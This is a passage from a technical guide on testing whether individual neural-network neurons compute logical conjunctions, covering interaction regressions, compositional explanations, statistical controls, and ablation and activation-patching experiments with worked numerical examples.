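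For a neuron, the two comparisons are both conditions against A only and both conditions against B only. They share the inputs on which both conditions hold, so they aren't independent, but Nichols and colleagues' test doesn't require independence. The smaller difference is 2.1 for the first neuron and 1.1 for the second. With enough inputs both neurons pass, because a neuron that adds two positive effects also reaches its maximum only when both conditions hold, so only the second requirement distinguishes them.

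A better way to test the second requirement is to set a margin in advance, such as 20% of the full response, and require the upper confidence limits for A only and B only to both lie below it. Finding "no significant difference" from the baseline does not meet the requirement, because a small enough sample will nearly always give that result. For the first neuron, the margin is 0.48. Suppose its activations on A only have a standard deviation of 0.6 and its baseline hardly varies. With 25 inputs, the upper 95% limit for A only is about 0.51, so the neuron fails. With 100 inputs, the limit is about 0.40, so it passes the A-only half of the requirement. The second neuron, at 1.3 and 1.1, exceeds the margin however large the sample.

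### Before and after the nonlinearity

These tests describe the neuron's response, but they don't show whether the neuron itself computes the conjunction. To find out, the tester fits the same regression to the pre-activation. This step is needed because the two formulas introduced earlier give the same activations. One neuron computes ReLU(2.2A + 2.1B − 1.9) from the separate conditions. The other computes ReLU(0.3A + 0.2B + 1.9C), where C is a signal from an earlier layer that has already combined A and B.

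| Input | Pre-activation, separate conditions | Pre-activation, ready-made signal C | Activation of either neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| A only | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Neither | −1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| b₃ | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The neuron that reads A and B separately has no interaction before the ReLU and an interaction of 1.9 after it, so it computes the AND itself. The neuron that reads C already has the whole interaction before the ReLU. Their pre-activations differ only in the row for neither condition, and the ReLU removes that difference by turning −1.9 into 0. Real neurons usually make part of the interaction and inherit the rest. The DeepMind team found that a median of about 23% was made at the neuron. The tester should apply the nonlinear function to each input's pre-activation before averaging, because averaging first can give a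 different result.

An inherited interaction can come from attention as well as from an earlier MLP neuron. For example, attention can produce one if the position of "cell" collects information about the topic and other positions don't. Transformers also rescale each vector to a standard size before it enters an MLP layer, and dividing by the vector's size can create a small interaction by itself.

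*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) applies the same reasoning to numbers rather than true-or-false conditions. It fits formulas to the pre-activations of neurons in the language model GPT-J as the model adds two numbers, a and b. The formulas rely mainly on separate terms for a and b in layers 14 to 18, and mainly on terms for a + b from layer 19 on. The earlier layers therefore combine a and b, and the later layers turn the result into an answer.

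### Gated neurons

A gated neuron has no single pre-activation, so the tester fits the regression three times: to the gate reading g, to the linear reading u and to the activation. If neither reading has an interaction but the activation does, the neuron makes the interaction. Multiplication makes this easy. When the gate is wide open, Swish(g) is close to g, and if g = g₀ + g₁A + g₂B and u = u₀ + u₁A + u₂B, the interaction of the product is

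b₃ = g₁u₂ + g₂u₁

Because no threshold is necessary, b₃ alone is even weaker evidence here than in a ReLU neuron. Suppose both readings equal A + B, a crude version of what Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. The activations for the four cases are then about 3.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0, so b₃ is about 2.1, even though each reading only adds A and B.

Negative values can also make b₃ misleading. If the gate reads A, and the linear reading is positive when B is true and negative when it is false, the means might be 2 for both, −2 for A only and 0 for the other two cases. Then b₃ is 4, but the neuron responds whenever A is true, and B only sets the sign. Gerstner and Schütze also warn against treating Swish as a ReLU, because a weakly negative gate reading gives a weakly negative output. Swish reaches its minimum of about −0.28 when g is about −1.3. If u is 4 there, the activation is −1.1, even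 though the gate is supposedly closed. The tester should therefore check that the single-condition means are neither far above nor far below the baseline, and look at the individual values, since positive and negative ones can cancel in a mean.

A single reading may respond to several things. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits the gate weights of a neuron in Google's Gemma 2 into parts, including one for words about time, one for negation and one for graphical interface code. For each part, a language model wrote 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 neutral ones, and a t-test compared their peak activations. This test can confirm that a part of the gate matters, but it can't show a conjunction with the linear reading, because the sentences don't vary the two independently.

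### The choice of scale

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale of measurement. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) makes this argument about psychology experiments, in which researchers might measure the probability of a response but want to draw conclusions about memory. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) calls an interaction removable if rescaling the values without changing their order can make it disappear. For example, replacing each value x in the means 3, 1, 1 and 0 with log₂(1 + x) gives 2, 1, 1 and 0, and b₃ falls from 1 to 0.

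Rescaling cannremove the interaction from an exact AND, because the three low means are equal and stay equal under any rescaling, while the fourth stays above them. Real means are never exactly equal, and a sufficiently extreme stretching of the small values would remove even the first neuron's interaction. But the closer the single-condition means are to the baseline, the more extreme the stretching has to be, which is another reason to require the stricter test.

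The scale is also less arbitrary for a neuron than for a memory test, because later layers receive the activation itself, multiplied by fixed weights. The neuron therefore passes on any interaction on that scale. The pre-activation is the other natural scale, because it is where the neuron adds up its inputs.

The problem returns when the tester converts activations into another measure. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, a paper on interactions in psychology, lists cases in which interactions appear or vanish, including yes-or-no outcomes and scales with a floor or a ceiling. Suppose a neuron is active on 80% of inputs with both conditions, on 20% with either one alone and on 1.5% with neither. The interaction is about 42 percentage points, but it is practically zero in log-odds, the scale that logistic regression uses.

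Domingue (2022) warns that regressions often produce spurious interactions when their assumptions don't fit the outcome. Activations after a ReLU fit the usual assumptions poorly because many are exactly zero and a few are very large. Instead of relying on the standard p-value, a tester can resample the data many times with replacement and see how much b₃ varies. If the inputs come from sentence patterns, the tester should resample whole patterns rather than individual sentences.

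### Correlated conditions and small cells

In ordinary text, "cell" occurs more often in prison passages than elsewhere. This correlation alone doesn't bias b₃, provided all four cases occur, but it does if passages with the same label differ in degree. Prison passages that contain "cell" may be more thoroughly about prisons than those that don't. If the topic adds 1.6 to the second neuron's activation in prison passages with "cell" and 1.1 in other prison passages, the mean for both conditions rises to 2.9 and b₃ to 0.5, even though the neuron still only adds the two effects. Measuring the activation on "cell" and on another word in the same passages removes the false interaction.

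The smallest of the four groups limits the precision. With group sizes n₁ to n₄, the standard error is

s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + 1/n₄)

At the frequencies assumed earlier, a million words of ordinary text contain only about 20 uses of "cell" in prison passages, and the standard error of b₃ is about 0.24s. A balanced set of 288 inputs, 72 per case, gives about the same standard error. If one case has no inputs, the data don't determine b₃.

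### Three conditions

With three conditions, the regression has eight coefficients: a constant, three for single conditions, three for pairs and one for the triple. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) gives the general AND gate for r conditions as ReLU(sum − r + 1), so the bias for three conditions is −2. With a bias of −1, the neuron is the counter described earlier, which activates when at least two of the three conditions hold.

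| | AND gate (bias −2) | In between (bias −1.5) | Counter (bias −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, all three hold | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Mean, any two hold | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mean, one or none holds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coefficient of each pair | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Coefficient of the triple | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the full regression, the counter has positive coefficients for all three pairs and a negative one for the triple, which makes it easy to identify. But a triple coefficient of zero is hard to interpret, because the neuron in the middle column has one even though it responds three times as strongly to all three conditions as to two. Comparing the means directly is clearer. If the neuron encodes the conjunction, its mean response to all three conditions should exceed each of the three mean responses with one condition missing, and those should be near the baseline.

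### Interactions in the brain

Neuroscientists have long used factorial tests of this kind to sort cells by selectivity. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity*, recorded from monkeys that compared the locations of two stimuli shown one after the other. The two factors were the location of a stimulus and whether it came first or second. They classed a cell as having nonlinear mixed selectivity if the interaction between the factors was significant at the 5% level. In the prefrontal cortex, 35 of 404 cells (8.7%) met this criterion, as did 29 of 654 (4.4%) in the parietal cortex. A 5% test would pick out about 33 of the 654 parietal cells even if none had an interaction, so the parietal figure alone is not evidence that such cells exist there.

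At the other extreme, *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* found a significant interaction in 99.9% of 1,000 units in a simulated reservoir, a kind of network whose internal connections are random and fixed. Neuroscientists are interested in such interactions because any departure from a sum, even an irregular one that isn't an AND, can help later cells separate more combinations of circumstances.

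### Searching for a logical rule

All the tests so far begin with a hypothesis about A and B. Other methods start from a long list of labelled concepts and search for the rule that fits the neuron best. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They first convert the activations into "active" or "inactive" and then score each formula by its intersection over union, or IoU:

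IoU = inputs where the neuron is active and the formula is true ÷ inputs where at least one of these holds

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two never coincide. It is one of the five measures, out of 18, that passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' checks. There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. At each length, the search keeps the ten best formulas and extends each one with every concept in turn to produce the candidates for the next length.

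Mu and Andreas applied this method to the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise scenes, using images labelled pixel by pixel for 1,105 concepts. The mean IoU was 0.059 with one concept per neuron and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. For one neuron, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rose to 0.17 with longer formulas, which included pitches, courts and stadiums but excluded football fields. In a sample of 128 neurons, Mu and Andreas judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Ten neurons had formulas of the form "this AND NOT that", such as (water OR river) AND NOT blue.

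Mu and Andreas also studied a language network that decides whether one sentence follows from another. The best five-concept formula for one of its neurons had an IoU of 0.123 and includes the conjunction that "man" appears in the first sentence and not in the second. Another neuron's formula reached 0.586. It mostly requires a noun in the first sentence and the absence of a few words from the second, and Mu and Andreas call the neuron's function unclear. These scores are hard to compare across neurons because a formula that is true of every input has an IoU equal to the share of inputs on which the neuron is active. A frequently active neuron can therefore get a high score from a formula that is true of almost every input.

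Making activations binary can also make a neuron that encodes an AND look like one that encodes an OR. For images, Mu and Andreas count the top 0.5% of activations as active, which would be 5,000 words in a million words of text. Suppose the first neuron in the running example responds to each word with the mean activation for that word's case. Its top 5,000 words are then the 20 uses of "cell" in prison passages, the 180 uses elsewhere and 4,800 other words in prison passages. "A OR B" gets an IoU of 0.97 and "A AND B" gets 0.004. "A OR B" also scores higher when every activation above zero counts as active, which is the rule Mu and Andreas use for the language network. A cut-off halfway up the neuron's range would give "A AND B" an IoU of 1, so a tester should repeat the search with several cut-offs.

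*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides each neuron's activations into five ranges and searches for a separate formula in each. One neuron responded to streets in all five ranges, in increasingly specific settings as the activation rose. But La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of neurons responded to unrelated concepts across the five ranges, though they stress that such judgements are subjective. They also warn that longer formulas raise the IoU artificially, so a higher IoU from a longer formula is weak evidence that a neuron follows a complex rule.

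Beam search can miss the best formula because it may discard a concept early that is useful only in combination with others. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that provably finds the formula with the highest IoU among those of a given length and structure. On the most demanding set of concepts, it took about 96 minutes per neuron, slightly less than plain beam search. Beam search returned a different formula for 9% of neurons in one image network, 23% in another and 39% in a third. Many of these cases involved AND or AND NOT, but the gain in IoU was small. In the first network, for instance, it rose from 0.073 to 0.077 on average.

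Some of the differences matter even when the scores are equal. For one neuron, beam search found "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which seems to mean that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. There is no evidence for this, because the images contain no ball pits in dining rooms. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same score but doesn't exclude ball pits in dining rooms. Before accepting a clause with AND or NOT, a tester should count the inputs that could have contradicted it.

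A formula is also limited to concepts that someone has labelled. Mu and Andreas describe a neuron that detects vertical rails. Their data had no label for vertical rails, so the neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". A complicated formula may therefore stand for a single condition that the data doesn't label. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) reduces this problem by having models label the images, so that users can add any concept they suspect the neuron detects.

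Decision trees are an alternative that doesn't require binary activations. A regression tree splits the inputs by whichever condition best separates high activations from low ones, then splits each part again. Each path through the tree is a conjunction, and several paths to high activations form an OR of ANDs. Researchers have fitted such trees to the neurons of OthelloGPT, a model trained on the board game Othello. Rule learners build an OR of ANDs more directly. They search for a conjunction that covers many active inputs and few inactive ones, set the covered inputs aside and repeat.

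Both kinds of method can make a neuron that adds its inputs look as if it computes a logical formula. A tree fitted to the second neuron of the running example has a path "A AND B" that leads to its highest value, 2.4. The other paths lead to 1.3, 1.1 and 0, which shows that the neuron is adding, since 1.3 and 1.1 sum to 2.4. When two conditions are strongly correlated, a tree may choose between them almost at random, so a tester should refit it on different samples and check whether the same conditions appear again.

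### Neurons as weighted sums of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng argue that logical formulas are poorly suited to describing neurons, because making activations binary loses information and logical formulas are much slower to find than linear ones. They instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum, such as w₁ × dog + w₂ × pet, where "dog" and "pet" are the probabilities that those concepts are present in the image. Their method fits a regression that favours few concepts, then builds a description of at most ten, adding each concept only if it improves the prediction enough.

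On new images, the predictions for neurons in ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations. The best earlier method in the comparison, which gives each neuron one label, reached 0.19. A correlation of 0.38 still accounts for only about 14% of the variation. Oikarinen and Weng think much of the difficulty is that many neurons may have no simple description.

Their formula has no product term, so it can't express A AND B unless the conjunction is itself on the list of concepts, as "flying bird" might be. But it may still fit an AND well. For a perfect AND gate and equal numbers of inputs in the four cases, the best weighted sum of A and B accounts for 67% of the variation, compared with only about 10% on ordinary text with the frequencies of the running example. The fit therefore depends heavily on the mixture of inputs, and a good fit on a balanced set doesn't rule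 out a conjunction. A fair test compares two formulas on the same new data, one with A and B and one that also has AB. Oikarinen and Weng mainly compared their formula with single labels, not with logical formulas, so their results don't show whether products would have helped.

### Controls

A search over many formulas will always find one that fits best, even if the neuron follows no rule, so testing on held-out data is essential here too. Oikarinen and Weng use 70% of their images to fit the description, 10% to adjust settings and 20% for the final score. Held-out scores can be close to chance. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), written rules for one group of sparse autoencoder features had a balanced accuracy of 0.54 on held-out tokens, where guessing gives 0.5.

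Testing many neurons also produces false discoveries. A layer with 3,072 neurons and a list of 100 conditions, which form 4,950 pairs, allows about 15 million tests. At the 5% significance level, about 760,000 would be significant even if no neuron encoded a conjunction. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so here it accepts only p-values below about 3 in a billion. A less demanding solution is to screen on half of the data and test only the few best candidates on the other half.

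A corrected p-value still doesn't show that an effect is large. *Darkness Visible* (2026) studies one MLP layer, starting from neurons selected by an earlier screen. To be selected, a neuron had to pass Bonferroni-corrected tests and favour one class of tokens over another more than tenfold. A screen for conjunctions could similarly require the single-condition means to stay within a fixed margin.

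To find out how well a search can score by chance, the tester assigns the labels to the inputs at random, reruns the entire search and records the best score. After many repetitions, the real score should exceed nearly all of the shuffled ones. But shuffling the labels breaks every connection between the conditions and the activations, so a higher real score shows only that some connection exists. Nichols and colleagues found the same weakness in the old imaging test. To test the interaction itself, the tester can fit the formula without AB, shuffle its errors, add them back to its predictions and refit the full formula to see how large b₃ becomes by chance.

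A further control is to run the analysis on an untrained network. When La Rosa and colleagues did this, their search still produced labels, typically unions of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey". They also found the same labels for the weakest activations of trained networks, where the labels are presumably just as uninformative.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, automatic descriptions of the features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The random copies' features responded mostly to one or a few particular tokens, while the trained models' features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. An untrained network can therefore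 contain a unit that responds to the word "cell". It is more informative to check whether more neurons pass the full four-cell test in the trained network than in a copy whose random weights have the same mean and variance.

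## Ablating the neuron and changing its inputs

The tests described so far use only the neuron's inputs and activations, so they would give the same results if every output weight were zero. Even a perfect fit to "A AND B" doesn't show that the network uses the neuron. To find out, the tester has to change the neuron's activation while the model runs and measure how the output changes, as researchers have done for pattern neurons in OthelloGPT and for a neuron that responds to German text. Changing the signals that reach the neuron shows whether its activation depends on both conditions.

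### What to put in place of the activation

To ablate a neuron, the tester replaces its activation before later layers receive it. The usual methods differ in the replacement value, and each relies on an assumption:

| Method | Replacement value | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Zero is a neutral value for this neuron |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a reference set | The average is neutral, and the reference set is suitable |
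| Resampling ablation | Its value on another input, drawn at random | The other inputs are a fair sample of normal activity |
| Activation patching | Its value on a chosen, matched input | The two inputs differ only in the condition being tested |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. The usual argument for resampling, which *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) attributes to Chan and colleagues, is that zero and the mean can both lie too far from activations the model could produce. Neither zero nor the mean is always less damaging. Setting the DeepMind team's baseball neuron to zero did more damage than setting it to its mean, but Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found the opposite in image networks.

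Replacing an activation can harm the model's predictions in two ways. It deletes information about the input that the activation passed to later layers, and it may also insert false information, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call spoofing. To isolate the harm from deletion, they search for the constant that does the least harm. They tested this on GPT-2 small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median attention head or MLP layer, the best constant did 11% as much harm as zero, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean. Spoofing therefore caused most of the harm from the other three replacements in this test. The search is easy for a single neuron because it involves only one number.

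For a neuron that is usually silent, the effect of mean ablation depends heavily on the reference set. At the frequencies assumed earlier, the first neuron of the running example has an average activation of about 0.001 on ordinary text, so mean ablation is nearly the same as zero ablation. On a balanced four-cell set, its average is 0.725. Replacing its activation with 0.725 lowers it when both conditions hold but raises it in the other three cases, where the neuron should be silent. The tester may then find effects that the rule doesn't predict. Zero is the better choice here because the neuron's activation is zero on most text.

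### Ablating the neuron in all four cases

The tester should decide in advance which output the rule ought to affect. Suppose that the first neuron's output weights raise the logit of "block", which is the score that the model gives the word before it turns scores into probabilities. This would be useful after "cell" in prison passages, where "cell block" is a common phrase. A natural measure is the loss on the next word, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually follows. With invented numbers, setting each neuron to zero might raise the average loss by these amounts:

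| Input | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| "cell" in a prison passage (A and B) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "cell" in another passage (A only) | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Another word in a prison passage (B only) | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Another word in another passage (neither) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ablating a rule detector should matter when both conditions hold and make little difference otherwise. The first neuron fits this description, but the second doesn't. The difference of differences is 0.40 − 0.03 − 0.02 + 0.00 = 0.35 for the first neuron and only 0.06 for the second.

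The low values in the first column add little to what the activations already showed, because setting a silent neuron to zero changes nothing, whether or not the network uses it. The 0.40 is the new information. To learn whether the neuron's silence matters in the other cases, the tester has to switch it on there.

Averaging the loss over ordinary text would hide the effect. A million words contain only 20 uses of "cell" in prison passages, so the average loss rises by only about 0.0001. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found the same problem in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. When they removed a unit that responds to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms.

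The measure can also create or hide an interaction. Lowering a word's logit by 1 raises its loss by 0.62 if the model gave the word a probability of 50%, but by only 0.02 if the probability was 99%. If the model is nearly certain of the next word in one of the four cases, ablation will seem harmless there. The tester should therefore also report the change in the logit of "block". *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the metric, replacement value and reference distribution as choices that affect the outcome of such experiments but that researchers often leave implicit.

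### Control neurons

A loss increase of 0.40 is hard to interpret without knowing how much ablating other neurons raises the loss. The controls should be random neurons from the same layer that are about as active as the tested neuron on the same inputs. Most neurons picked without regard to activity would be silent, and ablating them would do nothing. The controls should also have output weights of similar size, because ablating an active neuron with large output weights greatly changes the vector passed to later layers. If only 2 of 100 such controls raise the loss by 0.40 or more when both conditions hold, the tested neuron's effect is unusual.

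The tester also has to avoid choosing a neuron for its large effect and then presenting that effect as a finding. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the 0.1% of neurons that matter most for one task and replaces their activations with values from an alternative input. It measures the damage only on other tasks, since the neurons were chosen for their effect on the original one. For a single neuron, the tester can measure the effect on inputs that weren't used to select it.

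### Switching the neuron on when a condition is missing

The reverse test uses activation patching. The tester runs the model on "The prisoner drew a picture of the cell", records the neuron's activation at "cell", and copies it into a run on "The biologist drew a picture of the cell". This raises the activation there from about 0.3 to 2.4, while the inputs to the neuron's layer stay the same. If each unit of activation adds 0.6 to the logit of "block", the patch adds about 1.3, which would raise a 1% probability to 3.4%. Raising a control neuron's activation by the same amount should not make "block" more likely.

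Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying a value from the prisoner sentence into the biologist sentence tests whether the neuron is sufficient to cause the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. If the reverse test has no effect, the network may still use the neuron, because a later component may combine the neuron's signal with separate evidence of the topic. In that case, changing the neuron alone can't change the output.

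The patched value should be one that the neuron reaches naturally. Setting the neuron to 20 would probably change the output of any model, but no real input produces that value. Even natural values create a combination of activations that may never have occurred in the model, because the neuron indicates a prison while the rest of the network indicates biology.

Patching and ablation can also disagree because they measure different quantities. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified model in which components add their outputs and a linear function reads the sum. If β is the weight with which the output depends on a component, then:

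effect of patching = β × (value on the other input − value on this input)

effect of ablation = −β × (value on this input)

The size of a neuron's ablation effect does not limit the size of its patching effect, or the reverse. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 5.0 when both conditions hold and 4.6 otherwise. Zero ablation has a large effect in all four combinations of the conditions, but a patch between matched inputs changes the activation by only 0.4, because the neuron carries little information about the conjunction. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared patching and ablation of the same components in a pretrained language model and found that the effects differed in all five cases, by 0.22 to 0.85, where a patching effect of 1 is full recovery of the behaviour. The two methods should nearly agree for the first neuron of the running example,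 because its activation on a matched negative is close to zero.

### Removing the signal for one condition

Interventions on the neuron's output can't show where its response comes from, so the tester removes the network's internal signal for one condition, without changing the text, and checks whether the neuron stops responding. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination of the two words. Corrupting either the head's output or the representation of "Peace" stops the circuit from predicting "Prize". Restoring only one of them in a fully corrupted run doesn't recover the prediction, because the neuron responds only when both are present.

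In the running example, attention carries the topic from "prisoner" to the position of "cell". The tester can replace the attention output there with its value from the biologist sentence. A more precise version, path patching, changes only what one chosen component receives and leaves all other routes intact. This can separate the two neurons from the previous section that had identical activations, ReLU(2.2A + 2.1B − 1.9) and ReLU(0.3A + 0.2B + 1.9C), where C is the ready-made signal. Starting from an input where both conditions hold:

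| Signal that the tester removes from the neuron's input | Neuron that combines A and B | Neuron that reads C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Direct signal for the topic | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Direct signal for the word | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Combined signal C | 2.4 | 0.5 |

Only the neuron that combines the conditions itself nearly stops firing when the tester removes one of them from its inputs. If the tester instead removes the topic from the whole network, C disappears too, and both neurons' activations fall to 0.3.

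Adding a signal is as informative as removing one. Adding the topic signal when neither condition holds raises the first neuron's activation by only 0.2, while removing it when both hold lowers the activation by 2.1. For the second neuron, which adds its inputs, both changes are 1.1. An OR gate shows the opposite pattern from an AND gate, because adding one condition is enough to switch it on and removing one of two makes no difference. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts the connections in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit into AND gates, OR gates and adders. It finds that the inputs to an AND gate nearly always come from components with different functions, as they would if one component supplied the word and another the topic.

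A tester can also block attention to keep information about a condition from reaching the neuron. In a transformer that generates numerical answers, *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) blocks attention from the answer positions to one input digit, in a growing set of layers, and leaves all other connections unchanged. A tester could block attention from "cell" to "prisoner" in the same way and find the layer after which the neuron no longer depends on that connection. If the neuron stays active no matter which layers are blocked, it may be receiving information about the topic from another word. The tester should then remove all evidence of the topic before concluding that the neuron doesn't depend on it.

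### Selective neurons and important neurons

Ablation studies of image networks have shown that a neuron's response pattern is a poor guide to its importance. Morcos and colleagues gave every unit a selectivity score:

selectivity = (mean for its best class − mean for the other classes) ÷ (sum of the two)

The score is 1 if the unit responds to a single class and 0 if it responds equally to all. With the four cases of the running example as classes, the first neuron scores 0.87 and the second 0.5. Morcos and colleagues ablated each unit and measured the loss. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the loss after ablating it was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to increase the loss less. Early layers accounted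 for nearly all of this negative correlation.

Zhou and colleagues agreed that a unit's selectivity doesn't predict how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, but found that it helps predict the drop for the most affected class. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28%, while removing random units barely changed it. Barrett, Morcos and Macke's (2018) review, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, describes the relationship as significant but fairly weak, with an absolute correlation of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many others were unimportant.

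Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that ablating single units shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit that the rest of the network relies on, but not whether the network needed to learn selective units. They added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises selectivity. In one network, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without any loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. In another, lower selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2%. Training for higher selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tested.

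Meta AI (2020), whose researchers did this work, suggests that selectivity might be like a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel the car. The experiment doesn't fully support this comparison, because it shows only that a network can do the task without selective units. A network that has learned such units in ordinary training may still use them, as the bed unit shows. All these studies also concern responses to whole classes, not conjunctions.

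### Components that offset an ablation

A small ablation effect doesn't prove that a neuron is unimportant, because other components may make up for the loss. The best-known example is the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, write the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the logit margin between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

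Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect, and it is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components restored about 70% of the ablated component's contribution. A tester who measured only the net effect would underestimate the component's own contribution by a factor of about three.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that many of the backup components involved in "repair" are already active before the ablation, rather than switching on in response to it. They gave four language models statements to judge as true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the asserted fact, and measured the logit margin in favour of the correct verdict.

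Ahmad and colleagues first looked for neurons that support the correct verdict on both true and false statements. They found one in Llama 3 and two each in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, and called these the core. When they replaced the core's activation with its value on the partner statement, the margin, summed over the two statements, fell by 53% to 57%, depending on the model. They conclude that one or two neurons account for more than half of the verdict. But the swap also inserts the opposite signal, so if the core accounted for the whole verdict, the margin would reverse, which is a fall of 200%. If the effect is proportional to the change in activation, neutralising the core would lower the margin by about 26% to 28%, which is still a remarkable share for one or two neurons out of several hundred thousand.

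The next step was to put every possible replacement value on one scale. Let m be the midpoint between the core neuron's activations on the two statements, and let Δ be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement. Replacing the activation with v then gives a dose of

dose = 2(m − v) ÷ Δ

The dose is +1 if nothing changes, 0 at the midpoint and −1 for a full swap. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint m is 2. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which inverts the signal and takes it past the value for the false statement. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives a dose of +2, twice the normal signal.

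Mean ablation gives an average dose close to 0 if the reference set is balanced. But pairs with a small Δ can get large doses, and the largest in the study was 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set has a roughly equal chance of producing almost no change or almost a full swap. In the running example, zero ablation of the first neuron gives a dose of about −1.3 when the partner is a matched "A only" input, which is slightly more than a full swap.

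Ahmad and colleagues then measured 81 later units: neurons, and single directions in the outputs of attention heads and MLP layers. A unit's contribution E is the margin that the model loses when the unit takes its value from the partner statement. They measured E with the core at several doses and fitted a straight line:

E = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core is neutral, and γ (gamma) is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. A unit with a positive γ passes on the core's signal and is called a relay, while a unit with a negative γ opposes it and is called a counterweight.

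One neuron in Gemma 2 contributes about −2.1 to the margin, summed over a true and a false statement, when the core is intact, and about +1.1 after a full swap. The line through these two points has an intercept ("own") of about −0.5 and a slope (γ) of about −1.6. On the dose scale, the neuron was already opposing the core before the ablation, and its opposition shrank as the core's signal did. Someone who compared only the intact and the ablated model might conclude instead that the ablation had activated a backup.

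Of the 81 units, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". The study covers one kind of task at one position in the text, and the line holds only between doses of −1 and +1. In GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, 7 of the 10 heads that the intervention could reach also followed the law, and all 7 were counterweights.

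Ahmad and colleagues don't rule out that some components elsewhere really are dormant until an ablation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports mixed evidence. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one, the suppression that other heads normally exert fell almost to zero, much as the dose account would predict. But backup heads increased their contribution only after the researchers fully ablated the retrieval heads, not when they cut just the direct connection between the two groups, so a fixed direct link can't explain the increase.

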